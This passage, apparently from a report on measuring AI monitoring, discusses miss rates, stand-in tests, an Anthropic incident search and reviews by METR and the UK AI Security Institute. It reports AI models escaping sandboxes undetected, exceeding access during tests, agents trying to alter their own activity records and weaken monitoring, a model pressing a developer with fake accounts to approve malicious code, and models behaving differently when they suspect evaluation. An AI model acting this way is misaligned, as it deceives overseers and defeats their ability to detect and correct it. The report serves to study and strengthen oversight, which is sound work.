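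Researchers have the most trouble getting test data on honest people with long histories, because their records are private. A detector with a long memory is also most likely to flag these people wrongly. A company already has such records, so it could run its detector over the past year of activity by its 1,000 most active users and have someone check a sample of the alarms. If it tested only 30 users and had no false alarms, up to 9.5 percent of such users could still be at risk of one.

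These problems affect comparisons between detectors on the same sessions less than they affect absolute scores, because artificial traffic usually makes the task easier or harder for every detector. Several studies with different data and models found that combining sessions catches more split tasks than judging each session separately, so that conclusion is fairly safe. Failures on easy tests are also informative, because a detector that misses conspicuous attacks in simulated traffic is unlikely to do better against careful ones in real traffic. A company has to measure its own recall, false alarm rate and delays, because the published figures don't apply to it.

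### A search that missed an incident

Anthropic's records include a case where a search missed something real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

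Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts, using AI agents so that it could disclose quickly, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set in which the models also had internet access. This set contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

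Finding known cases again is a useful check, much like a stand-in test. But even with four out of four found, the miss rate could be as high as 53 percent by the formula above. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the wider search. Planting a few hundred altered transcripts of different kinds would have given a much better estimate of what the search could miss.

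### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. The report concerns models that act harmfully without anyone asking, and part of its argument depends on monitoring.

According to a reader's summary, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a harmful model would probably make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors. The company would probably detect at least one and could then limit the damage.

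The third step matters most for slow abuse. If the monitor has a 5 percent chance of catching each attempt and the chances are independent, it has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 60 attempts. But the copying agent's 1,200 attempts all look like ordinary work, so if the monitor judges each read separately, more reads barely raise the chance of detection. A company that uses this argument should plant repeated attempts and measure how quickly the chance of detection rises.

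Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

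A lack of alarms is good evidence that the risk is not higher only if someone has tested the monitor's sensitivity to the kind of behaviour in question. Without a measured miss rate for that behaviour, a period without alarms could mean that nothing happened or that the monitor can't detect it.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitoring. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

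Anthropic has since changed its terms for outside evaluators, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff were receiving roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Evaluators with this access could in principle plant test cases and follow them through the company's monitoring, which they could not do by reading a report.

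### The UK institute's findings

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses "monitorability" to mean how well others can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked well for the systems of the time, but relied on properties that were likely to erode. It warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties.

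In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. One is models' need to write out their reasoning, which gives a monitor something to read. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives some of the figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

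Another test measured how often a model could escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, escaped undetected in 45 percent of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64 percent of all runs, so its overall success rate was about 16 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions.

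Each of these tests covered a single task, so they don't show how often monitoring would miss a campaign lasting several months. The results are still discouraging for detecting slow abuse. AISI considers monitoring most useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but opening one unnecessary customer record is easy to hide and takes little planning. Counts from a database log that the agent can't edit don't depend on written reasoning, so they should lose less value as models improve.

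The developers' own reports show the same trend. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. AISI does not expect the decline in monitorability to reverse by itself, so a company should repeat its stand-in tests whenever it changes models.

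### Systems that recognise tests

A test measures ordinary behaviour only if the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

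A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly distort the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.2 percent of them, a twenty-fifth of the rate when it suspects nothing. This is an extreme case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may reject it or behave the same way regardless. The 96 percent figure therefore doesn't show how inaccurate the results are.

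In an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. Either would produce the same good result in the test. The experts AISI interviewed in May also disagreed about how much planted test scenarios prove. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

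A stand-in campaign avoids part of this problem because a script adds the extra reads, so no model has to decide whether to misbehave. It measures how well the company would detect a theft, whoever was behind it, but not how likely the company's agents are to start one. However, the monitor may also be a language model, and it could score the planted records differently if they look artificial.

The company can learn how its agents behave on their own by comparing their behaviour in tests with their ordinary work. The innocent agents in the example open about four records a day by mistake. If the same agents make no such mistakes in a test environment with the same workload, something about the test has changed their behaviour, and a clean test result is weak evidence about the live system.
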